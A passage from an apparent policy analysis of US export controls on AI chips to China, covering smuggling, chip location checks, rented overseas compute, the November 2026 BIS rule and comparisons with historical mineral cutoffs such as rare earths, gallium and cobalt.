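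CNAS also wants Congress to reward whistleblowers with a share of the fines, as the US financial regulator does. This could help because smuggling requires people to sell, ship and install the chips, and any of them might report the others. CNAS also proposes requiring exporters to notify BIS whenever a restricted chip changes owner.

Its most ambitious proposal is to have chips prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and return it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

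greatest possible distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and all of mainland China is farther than that. A slower answer doesn't show where the chip is, because ordinary network delays could explain it. A chip that stops answering might be broken, switched off or in China, but BIS would at least know which chip to look for and who had bought it. These checks would make Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate less of a guess.

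Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Smugglers' customers are unlikely to install it, so location checks would probably have to be compulsory to catch them. CNAS suggests that BIS could make such checks a condition of export licences.

### How much computing China rents

Location checks can't detect renting, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. The customer sends programs and data to the chip abroad over the internet and gets the results back the same way. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that American officials had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power this way was not an export. A Chinese company that was not under sanctions could therefore generally rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not buy for use in China.

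Cloud providers don't publish how much computing Chinese companies rent, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they don't appear to give the figure to the US government either. Providers based in the United States own about 80% of the advanced AI compute sold since 2022, so American companies probably hold much of this information. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that a US agency had begun to map these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, drew attention to them.

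The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The total also includes Chinese-made chips and legal imports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives the underlying figures.

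| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All other sources | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total available to China | 4.6 | 8.8 |

Renting would therefore account for more than two-fifths of the growth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), but it also finds that rented and Chinese-made chips provide most of that total. The estimates may differ partly because the groups made their counts at different times and the total is growing quickly.

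The institute's figure for smuggling looks low next to Epoch AI's. Seven per cent of 8.8 million is about 620,000, slightly less than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already delivered by the end of 2025. Either the institute thinks smugglers had delivered much less by then, or it expects hardly any more chips to get through.

The forecast's assumption about legal sales looks high. It has American-designed chips supplying about 65% of China's compute in 2027. Subtracting the rented and smuggled chips leaves roughly 2.3 million H100-equivalents bought legally. Epoch AI's figures imply that China's legal imports and domestic production through 2025 totaled only about 1.2 million. Most of the legal purchases would therefore have to arrive in 2026 and 2027, which would require Beijing to let in far more H200s than it has so far. The forecast came out before Nvidia stopped shipping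 the H200 and before BIS restricted renting, so it describes where China was heading under the policies of October 2026.

The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best American models are only about six and a half months ahead. It attributes part of China's success to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, whether the chips are in China or abroad. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations that Chinese companies distill aggressively.

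### The November 2026 rule

The House of Representatives tried to deal with renting first by passing the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of restricted chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in the agency's authority over cloud services. BIS acted without waiting for the bill, which still needed the Senate's approval.

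The new rule addresses the gap by controlling the supply of chips to data centres instead of the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence if it later switches to Chinese ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

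"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million on TPP, the measure of processing power that BIS also uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H200s. The rule adds together the scores of data centres that share work over a network, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large job among connected sites.

The limit is high enough for a university project or a small company, but not for the arrangements that matter most. If Chinese companies rented a million H100-equivalents in 2026, that was more than 1,300 times the limit. BIS wants to stop companies in these countries from using American chips to train advanced models, according to the text quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

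The licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are a separate requirement and apply even if no Chinese customer is involved. The table lists the main terms.

| | Data centres with Chinese customers | Chips going to the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | To or within the five countries |
| Main exception | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media | Buyers with a US headquarters or US parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
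| Start | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Extra time | Existing services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027 | 30 days for some shipments already on their way |

American buyers who use the exception must still follow the rules on Chinese customers. An American cloud company can keep importing chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it uses them to provide a Chinese company with more computing power than the rules permit. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

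### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing then kept the trade truce. The industry's objections are more technical. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on export controls, expects major effects on many industries and suggests they comment on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Cloud companies that thought they were following the law could now worry about penalties for past deals.

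The five countries have reason to resent the rule too. Their cloud companies will have to wait for licences, while American competitors in the same city won't. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Still, the rule affects far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule, which drew protests from American partners and allies before Washington dropped it.

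Some of these governments had already acted against smuggling. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips that July. They can search warehouses and question local companies, which BIS can't easily do from Washington. But these countries also earn money from data centres with Chinese customers. This industry is growing, so they could lose much more by helping to end legal rentals than by helping to catch smugglers.

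Enforcing the rental limits also requires knowing who the customers are. The legal test is what the supplier knows, so suppliers and data centres have to investigate who ultimately owns each customer. ServerNews reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington research group, has called for stricter identity and ownership checks on companies that rent chips. A large data centre probably knows its biggest customers, because they sign long contracts and pay large bills, but the owner of a small company that rents through a reseller is harder to trace.

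The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen that happen before. BIS now has to decide on licences and investigate violations under a rule it didn't design, on a budget that was already too small for smuggling cases. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers whether Washington will enforce its technology controls firmly or trade them away, and thinks something in between is more likely.

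Washington has strong leverage over data centres that want to keep growing. Those that already serve Chinese companies must get a licence by February or "face future export restrictions". The chips they already own will keep working, but a cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's next generation will soon lose customers to one that can. The threat matters much less to an owner who plans to run old chips until they wear out.

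### What withdrawing access would do

Renting chips has no close equivalent in minerals. Once a factory has bought gallium, the seller can't take it back, and the factory can build up a stock before the next cutoff. A company that rents chips can't save unused computing time for later, and the data centre can end its access within minutes.

The nearest parallel to renting chips abroad is the ore that the American owners of Mountain Pass used to send to China for refining. They too were buying a service that China could refuse to provide, but they owned the ore and could sell it elsewhere or store it. A Chinese AI company renting chips in a Malaysian data centre has no such fallback, because it doesn't own the chips.

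Some analysts who want to limit China's computing power therefore prefer renting chips to selling them. In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue that outright sales shrink the American lead for little benefit. A Chinese owner can use a smuggled or legally exported chip for years, whatever Washington does later. A rented chip stays under the control of a company that wants more American chips and can record how much computing each customer uses.

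But Chinese companies know they could lose this access, and every sudden restriction gives them another reason to buy Huawei chips instead. Refusing the licences would also use up the leverage that renting creates, since Washington could no longer threaten to cut off access. It could still offer to restore access in a later deal.

China could immediately lose a lot of computing power. If BIS refused every licence and nothing else changed, the Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to about 6 million. A cutoff would take away computing power that companies were already using, whereas a ban on new chipmaking machines mainly slows future growth.

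A cutoff of rented computing could not take back the models that companies had already trained. A trained model is a file, which a company can copy to China and run on Huawei's chips. Companies renting now therefore have a reason to finish their largest training runs before 17 February, much as Chinese firms stocked up on foreign memory before the American controls of December 2024.

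## Where the comparison between minerals and chips holds and where it fails

Renting out computing power has no close mineral equivalent, but the other chip controls resemble the mineral cutoffs in several ways. For each case, the table shows how soon users found relief, how they substituted, who became a new supplier, how much supply got past the restrictions, and what the restricting government gained or suffered.

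| Case | Relief | Substitution | New supply | Leakage | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet manganese, 1948 | About a year | Very little | India, Gold Coast, South Africa, later Brazil | None known | No known concession; Moscow lost its largest customer |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Partial, over decades | Soviet copies, usually years behind | Soviet industry | Heavy | Probably slower Soviet progress; quarrels between allies |
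| Zaire's cobalt, 1978 | About four years | Fast in magnets, slow in jet engines | By-product cobalt, recycling | No ban to evade | None sought |
| Indonesian nickel ore, since 2014 | Months for the price, but dependence grew | Philippine ore | Smelters in Indonesia | No clear evidence | Large foreign investment; defeat at the World Trade Organization |
| Congolese cobalt, since 2025 | Partial after about 14 months | Cobalt-free batteries | Recycling, Indonesia | No clear evidence | More revenue at first; a second halt in November 2026 |
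| Chinese rare earths, 2010–2015 | Two to five years | Thriftier use, but slow in car motors | Lynas survived, Molycorp failed | Heavy | Little gained from Japan; defeat at the World Trade Organization |
| Chinese gallium, germanium and antimony, since 2023 | Over a year for antimony; gallium and germanium still very expensive | Possible in flame retardants, poor in many defence uses | Mostly still planned | Heavy for antimony | Washington kept adding chip rules |
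| Chinese rare earths, since 2025 | Good for magnets, poor for yttrium | Little so far | Lynas; most other projects years away | Unclear | Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule |
| AI chips, since 2022 | Partial after four years | Huawei chips, larger systems, better software | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's output of AI compute | About 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Lost American sales; bargaining over the controls |
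| Chipmaking tools, since 2019 | None for EUV | Repeated DUV exposure | Chinese etching and deposition tools | Old parts and former ASML staff | Friction with the Netherlands and Japan |
| Rented computing, since November 2026 | Too early to judge | Huawei or smuggled chips | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Chinese threats, but the truce held |

Shortages eased quickly when other producers could already ship more, as India and the Gold Coast could in 1949, or when manufacturers had already tested a way to do without the material, as battery makers had with cobalt. Gallium users had neither advantage, and their shortage has lasted. AI chips look more like gallium. The companies that make the best chips, memory and lithography machines are in the United States or allied countries and have little spare capacity. Huawei's chips give China a tested alternative, but they are much weaker.

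A long shortage has not reliably produced political gains. Gallium stayed scarce outside China for three years while Washington kept adding chip rules. China's clearest success, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, came three weeks after it announced its October 2025 controls, before anyone knew how long they would last. Indonesia also did well, because it wanted foreign companies to build smelters that they could run at a profit.

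### Camba's argument that chip controls will last longer

Camba compares the two chokepoints on five dimensions and concludes that Washington's leverage would have lasted longer if both governments had pushed their 2025 restrictions to the limit.

| Dimension | Camba on rare earths | Camba on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Pressure is strongest at the start, then high prices attract governments and investors | Controls stop Chinese firms from learning by working with the best technology |
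| Replaceability | Ore is plentiful elsewhere, and Western companies developed the refining methods | American and allied firms supply about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban raises costs for China's own manufacturers | Rules can set exact performance limits |
| Feedback | Each use builds support for other suppliers | Chinese purchases of permitted chips pay for better American ones |
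| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs make refining harder to maintain | Deep capital markets keep American companies ahead |

China restricted rare earths again in 2025, with more success than before, because it still dominated the industry. Camba calls rare earths a "single-use weapon", and the price effect of one cutoff does tend to fade, as it did after 2011. But China's control of the industry grew. It makes almost 95% of the world's permanent magnets, up from around half two decades ago, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. That share kept rising after the 2010 crisis.

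Production of other minerals has also become more concentrated. The IEA found that, across six minerals including copper, nickel and cobalt, the average share of the three largest refining countries rose from about 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024. Akimitsu calculates that the concentration index for gallium production rose from 9,401 to 9,804 between 2020 and 2025, even though China's restrictions had made gallium far more expensive elsewhere.

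Rare-earth refining is the exception, and it partly supports Camba. In July 2026 the IEA reported a modest fall in concentration because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, where Lynas has its refinery. Governments had funded both. For the other minerals, the top refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Prices alone seem to have done much less than Camba expects. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that global investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, the year of China's most disruptive controls. That total includes many minerals that China did not restrict, so it is weak evidence about rare earths in particular.

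Camba's best point is that chipmaking tools are harder to replace than refined minerals. No company outside ASML sells an EUV machine, whereas several countries can refine rare earths. But Camba counts large Western ore reserves as an advantage when the bottleneck is refining. Camba also accepts that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer to replace, and those are the metals China has restricted most. Camba cites America's synthetic rubber programme of the 1940s and its Covid vaccine programme as proof that governments can overcome shortages quickly. China can run emergency programmes too, and its chip investment funds are an example.

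The claim about precision looks wrong for minerals. Camba cites a rise of about 40% in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, which raised costs for Chinese magnet makers. But neither metal was among the seven that China had restricted that April. Export limits have usually given Chinese manufacturers a cost advantage. SCI's *Critical minerals supply chain worries go from risk to reality* reports that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost five times as much in Europe as in China. Chinese officials can also choose which countries get licences.

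The chip rules set exact limits, so designers know what they may still build, a drawback that Camba leaves out. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand of them for the models that made it famous.

The claim about feedback is out of date. Camba wrote in January 2026, when Chinese companies seemed likely to keep buying permitted American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a market in which Nvidia's share had fallen to zero and Beijing wanted domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. Huawei's expected revenue is about 70% of what Nvidia earned in China in its best recent year. Chinese customers are therefore paying for Huawei's next generation of chips, though Nvidia can still pay for its own from sales elsewhere.

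Camba considers whether each country can afford to keep up its advantage, and is probably right that the United States can. But politics was a bigger weakness than money in 2025, when Washington traded away several controls while China kept its April licensing system. Teer adds that Beijing said it would use the Busan pause to "study and refine" its suspended controls. Camba acknowledges that the rare-earth threat won the pause in the Affiliates Rule but treats this as a short-term gain.

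Camba's forecast assumes that both governments fully enforce their bans. If they do, the ranking is probably right, mostly because EUV machines are so hard to replace. But a president facing closed car factories can give up a chip control that might have worked for another ten years.

### The case that restrictions create competitors

Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the opposite of what Camba expects, because controls give the target a strong reason to develop alternatives. They think a country does better to keep investing in new technology.

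*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS paper by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch on how Chinese companies respond to American export controls. "Design-out" means replacing an American product with an equivalent from elsewhere, as when a Chinese factory installs a Chinese etching machine. "Design-around" means finding a method that no longer needs the restricted product, as Huawei hopes to do by stacking layers of circuitry instead of printing finer circuits. Both weaken a control over time, and both can cause American companies to lose customers permanently.

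The United States can, however, both invest in new technology and restrict exports, unless the lost sales reduce its companies' research. The same work cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the controls. The study covers only the first two years of the controls, when demand for AI chips was rising almost everywhere.

New competitors are much better protected from imports in chips than they were in minerals. Most new mines failed once prices fell, whether or not the restricting country was holding prices down to deter competitors. Huawei is safer because Beijing could keep limiting imports of Nvidia's chips even if Washington dropped its controls. China's industry is also much better at absorbing new technology than the Soviet industry that Lind and Mastanduno describe.

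But Huawei's survival alone would not make the controls pointless. Its chips would also have to become good and plentiful enough that Chinese companies lost little by going without Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in the Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chip went from being about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 to three times as fast in 2025.

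Their own figures for individual chips are less encouraging for Huawei. The table shows peak speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Year | Huawei's best chip | Nvidia's best chip | Nvidia's speed ÷ Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 256 | 125 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 256 | 312 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 376 | 989 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 752 | 2,250 | 3.0 |

Huawei's first big AI chip, in 2019, was twice as fast on paper as Nvidia's best. TSMC made Huawei's processors until Washington cut off that supply in 2020. Huawei has fallen behind since then, even though it obtained some TSMC processors through a shell company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that the best American chips would be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. The controls don't account for all of the growing gap, because Nvidia also had far more money to spend once the AI boom began.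 Even so, Huawei came closest to Nvidia when it could use the same foundries as everyone else.

### Materials that run out and machines that last

A factory uses up a mineral as it makes its products. If it needs 100 kg of dysprosium a month and has 300 kg in stock, a complete cutoff stops production after three months. A company with 100,000 AI chips still has nearly all of them three months after a ban, and can keep running them for years.

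This difference depends on the buyer's business as well as on the goods. A rare-earth magnet also lasts for years, and a car with one keeps running through an embargo. The embargo hurts carmakers because they earn their money from new cars. An AI company earns money from chips it already owns, so a ban mostly slows its growth. Huawei is in the same position as carmakers when it buys foreign memory.

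Existing chips lose value even if they never break. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, compares them with the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s. Many of the companies failed, but their cables later became part of the internet. AI chips depreciate much faster because newer ones are far more efficient. If speeds double every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's 16-bit performance, a new chip is about eleven times as fast as a five-year-old one (2^(5/1.43) ≈ 11).

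Stockpiling therefore also works better for minerals than for chips. Gallium bought in 2022 was just as useful in 2026, and worth more. The H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong fall further behind newer chips every month. A country can prepare for a mineral cutoff years in advance, but a large reserve of unused AI chips would be a poor investment.

A ban on new chips also leaves the target able to do everything it could do before. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have equal computing power, and the American company doubles its own every year while the Chinese company can't add any. After three years the American company has eight times as much, but the Chinese company can still train every model it could train on the day of the ban.

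### Catching a target that moves

A new dysprosium refinery has a fixed technical target, because the purity that magnet makers need in 2026 will probably still be good enough in 2036. The price it has to match can fall, though, since the dominant producer can cut its own. A company trying to replace Nvidia, by contrast, has to match chips that keep improving while it develops its own.

How long that takes depends on the difference between the two rates of progress:

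years to catch up = D ÷ (1/r − 1/f)

Here D is the number of doublings by which the rival is behind, r is the number of years the rival's performance takes to double, and f is the number of years the leader's takes. Suppose the leader's chips double in speed every 2 years and the rival starts two doublings behind, so its chips are a quarter as fast. If the rival also doubles every 2 years, it stays 4 years behind. If it doubles every 1.5 years, it catches up after 2 ÷ (1/1.5 − 1/2) = 12 years.

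Making more chips changes the result, because total computing power is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. The table shows how far ahead the leader is in the computing power it produces each year.

| Rival's chip speed doubles every | Rival's number of chips, relative to the leader | Leader's advantage at the start | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Equal | 4× | 4× | 4× |
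| 1.5 years | Equal | 4× | 2× | None |
| 3 years | Equal | 4× | 8× | 16× |
| 2 years | Four times as many | None | None | None |
| 3 years | Four times as many | None | 2× | 4× |
| 2 years | A quarter as many at first, then doubling every 3 years | 16× | 4× | None |

A rival whose chips are a quarter as fast as the leader's can match the leader's total computing power at once by making four times as many. If its chips also improve more slowly, it has to keep raising that multiple to stay level. In the last row, the rival's chips never get closer to the leader's in speed, but it still catches up in total computing power after 12 years, when it makes four times as many chips.

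Huawei's position in 2026 is worse than any of these starting points. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia ships about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, a gap of between four and five doublings. If the computing power Huawei ships doubled relative to Nvidia's every three years, Huawei would need about 14 years to catch up.

Huawei has enough silicon to make many more chips, but memory limits its output more tightly. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion smuggling in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese firms could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

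A chipmaker can also increase its output and still fall further behind a competitor. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes an optimistic projection from the Council on Foreign Relations in which Huawei's production rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, but its computing power falls from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

How far a chip trails in performance depends on both the lag in years and the pace of progress. At the 1.43-year doubling time, a chip four years behind is about one-seventh as fast, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. Memory bandwidth doubles only about every 3.4 years, so the same lag leaves Huawei with a little under half of Nvidia's bandwidth. If Nvidia's progress slowed until speeds doubled every four years, a Huawei chip four years behind would be half as fast as Nvidia's, and Washington's lead would shrink even though the lag in years hadn't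 changed.

Policy can also narrow a gap much faster than engineering can. When Trump cleared the H200 for sale, the gap in raw power between Nvidia's best chip and the best legal export shrank by almost three doublings. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the gap in computing power per dollar halved, from 5.16 to 2.57. If a rival doubled its chips' raw power every 1.5 years and the leader did so every 2, the rival would need about 16 years to narrow the raw-power gap by as much.

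Because AI keeps advancing, there is good reason to expect the gap between the United States and a rival to last, but a lasting gap doesn't keep the rival below a fixed level of capability. If American companies can build a certain model or weapon today, a country that stays four years behind can build it in four years, however far ahead the Americans are by then. The gap is therefore less reassuring to anyone worried about a particular use of AI.

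### Knowing how to refine and how to build tools

*Chips for rare earths is US-China circuit breaker*, an August 2025 Reuters column in The Sun, argues that China's hold on rare earths is easier to break than the American-led hold on chips. The science of refining is well established, and companies outside China already refine rare earths on a smaller scale. Chinese chipmakers, however, need advances in design, equipment, precision tools and software all at once, and suppliers in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of these.

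That is broadly right, though refining also takes skills that can't be learned from a textbook. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in December 2023 China banned exports of machinery for making rare-earth magnets, and compares the ban with American controls on chipmaking tools. China would have little reason to withhold the machines, or the refining know-how it restricted later, if foreign companies could easily do without them.

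The time needed still differs a good deal between minerals and chips. Lynas got its Malaysian refinery running about six years after the government approved it. ASML needed 13 years to bring EUV into commercial use, even though it already had most of the world's best suppliers.

A country is less likely to succeed when it has to master several steps. If it has a 70% chance of mastering each of five steps by a certain date, and the chances are independent, it has only a 17% chance of mastering all five (0.7⁵). The real chances are probably linked, because the same government pays for all the work and engineers move between companies, so 17% is too pessimistic. Rare-earth magnets also require several steps. OGN, an energy trade magazine, reports an IEA estimate that planned refineries could handle only two-thirds of expected rare-earth mine output in 2035, and planned magnet factories only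 a third.

But mineral buyers can divide these steps among themselves. Australia can mine the ore, Malaysia can refine it, and Japan can make the magnets. No country friendly to China has an advanced lithography industry, so China has to do nearly everything itself. This difference may matter more than whether refining is easier to learn than toolmaking, but it depends on the Netherlands and Japan keeping their controls.

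### How soon each shortage hurts

A missing mineral can stop production within weeks. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that when a natural disaster hits a supplier, its customers also suffer large losses, especially if the input is specialised and hard to replace. A cutoff in a small market can therefore do a lot of damage. According to The Sun, worldwide sales of rare earths were $3.5 billion in 2024, compared with more than $600 billion for semiconductors.

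Some factories are more exposed than others. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia had about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets in stock. But the first few factories to close attract voters' and politicians' attention, even if most of the industry could have waited longer.

The effects of a chip shortage are harder to see. Camba writes that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs because they lacked chips. Postponing a training run doesn't close a factory and may never make the news. The model arrives later or is weaker than it might have been, and outsiders can't easily measure the delay or the lost capability.

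Mineral restrictions take effect faster than chip controls, so they are better for winning a quick concession, while chip controls are better for slowing a rival over many years. This also gives China an advantage when both sides use their chokepoints at once, because China can answer a new chip rule with a mineral cutoff that hurts American companies before the rule has much effect on Chinese ones.

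Camba's point that cutoffs prompt a strong response applies here too, since visible damage persuades governments to pay for new mines. But chip controls have prompted an equally determined response from Beijing without closing any factories. The Chinese government was already worried about depending on foreign technology, so it did not need a sudden crisis to convince it.

### Successful threats and missing cases

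Historical cases of cutoffs leave out threats that worked without being carried out. Suppose governments make 100 threats, and in 40 cases the target gives in at once. The other 60 targets expect to cope with a cutoff, and only 15 of them give in after it starts. A study of only the cutoffs would find a success rate of 25%, although 55% of all the targets gave in.

Lists of cutoffs can miss threats that worked. China suspended its extraterritorial rare-earth rule, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in return. Historians might have overlooked the Chinese rule if the talks had been private. Chinese officials also reportedly threatened Japan in 2024 over limits on chipmaking tools. If the Japanese government quietly dropped a planned restriction as a result, no list of cutoffs would include that threat.

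The evidence on chip controls has a different gap. Washington mainly wants to keep computing power from China, which it can do only by actually imposing the controls. It is therefore easy to count the controls, the smuggling and the new Chinese chips, but hard to count the models and weapons that China would have built with more computing power.

The mineral cases are also too few to give a reliable success rate. The price effect has largely faded in four of them: manganese, Zaire's cobalt, the rare earths of 2010 and antimony. Indonesia's nickel policy, the gallium and germanium curbs and the 2025 rare-earth controls still have a strong effect, and the outcome of Congo's quotas is still uncertain. Even if the seven clearer cases were a random sample, three successes out of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

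The seven cases are far from a random sample. Four involve the same Chinese government, which learned from its failures in 2010. Two of the three restrictions that still work began in 2023 or later, so they, like the chip controls, have had less time to fade than the older restrictions.

The chip controls on China were also weaker than they could have been. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Washington introduced them piece by piece, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile and set up shell companies. The results are therefore evidence only about gradual, leaky controls. A sudden, complete ban might have worked better, or it might have provoked a much harsher response. China has likewise never stopped all its rare-earth exports at once, so the effects of a full cutoff are unknown in both cases.
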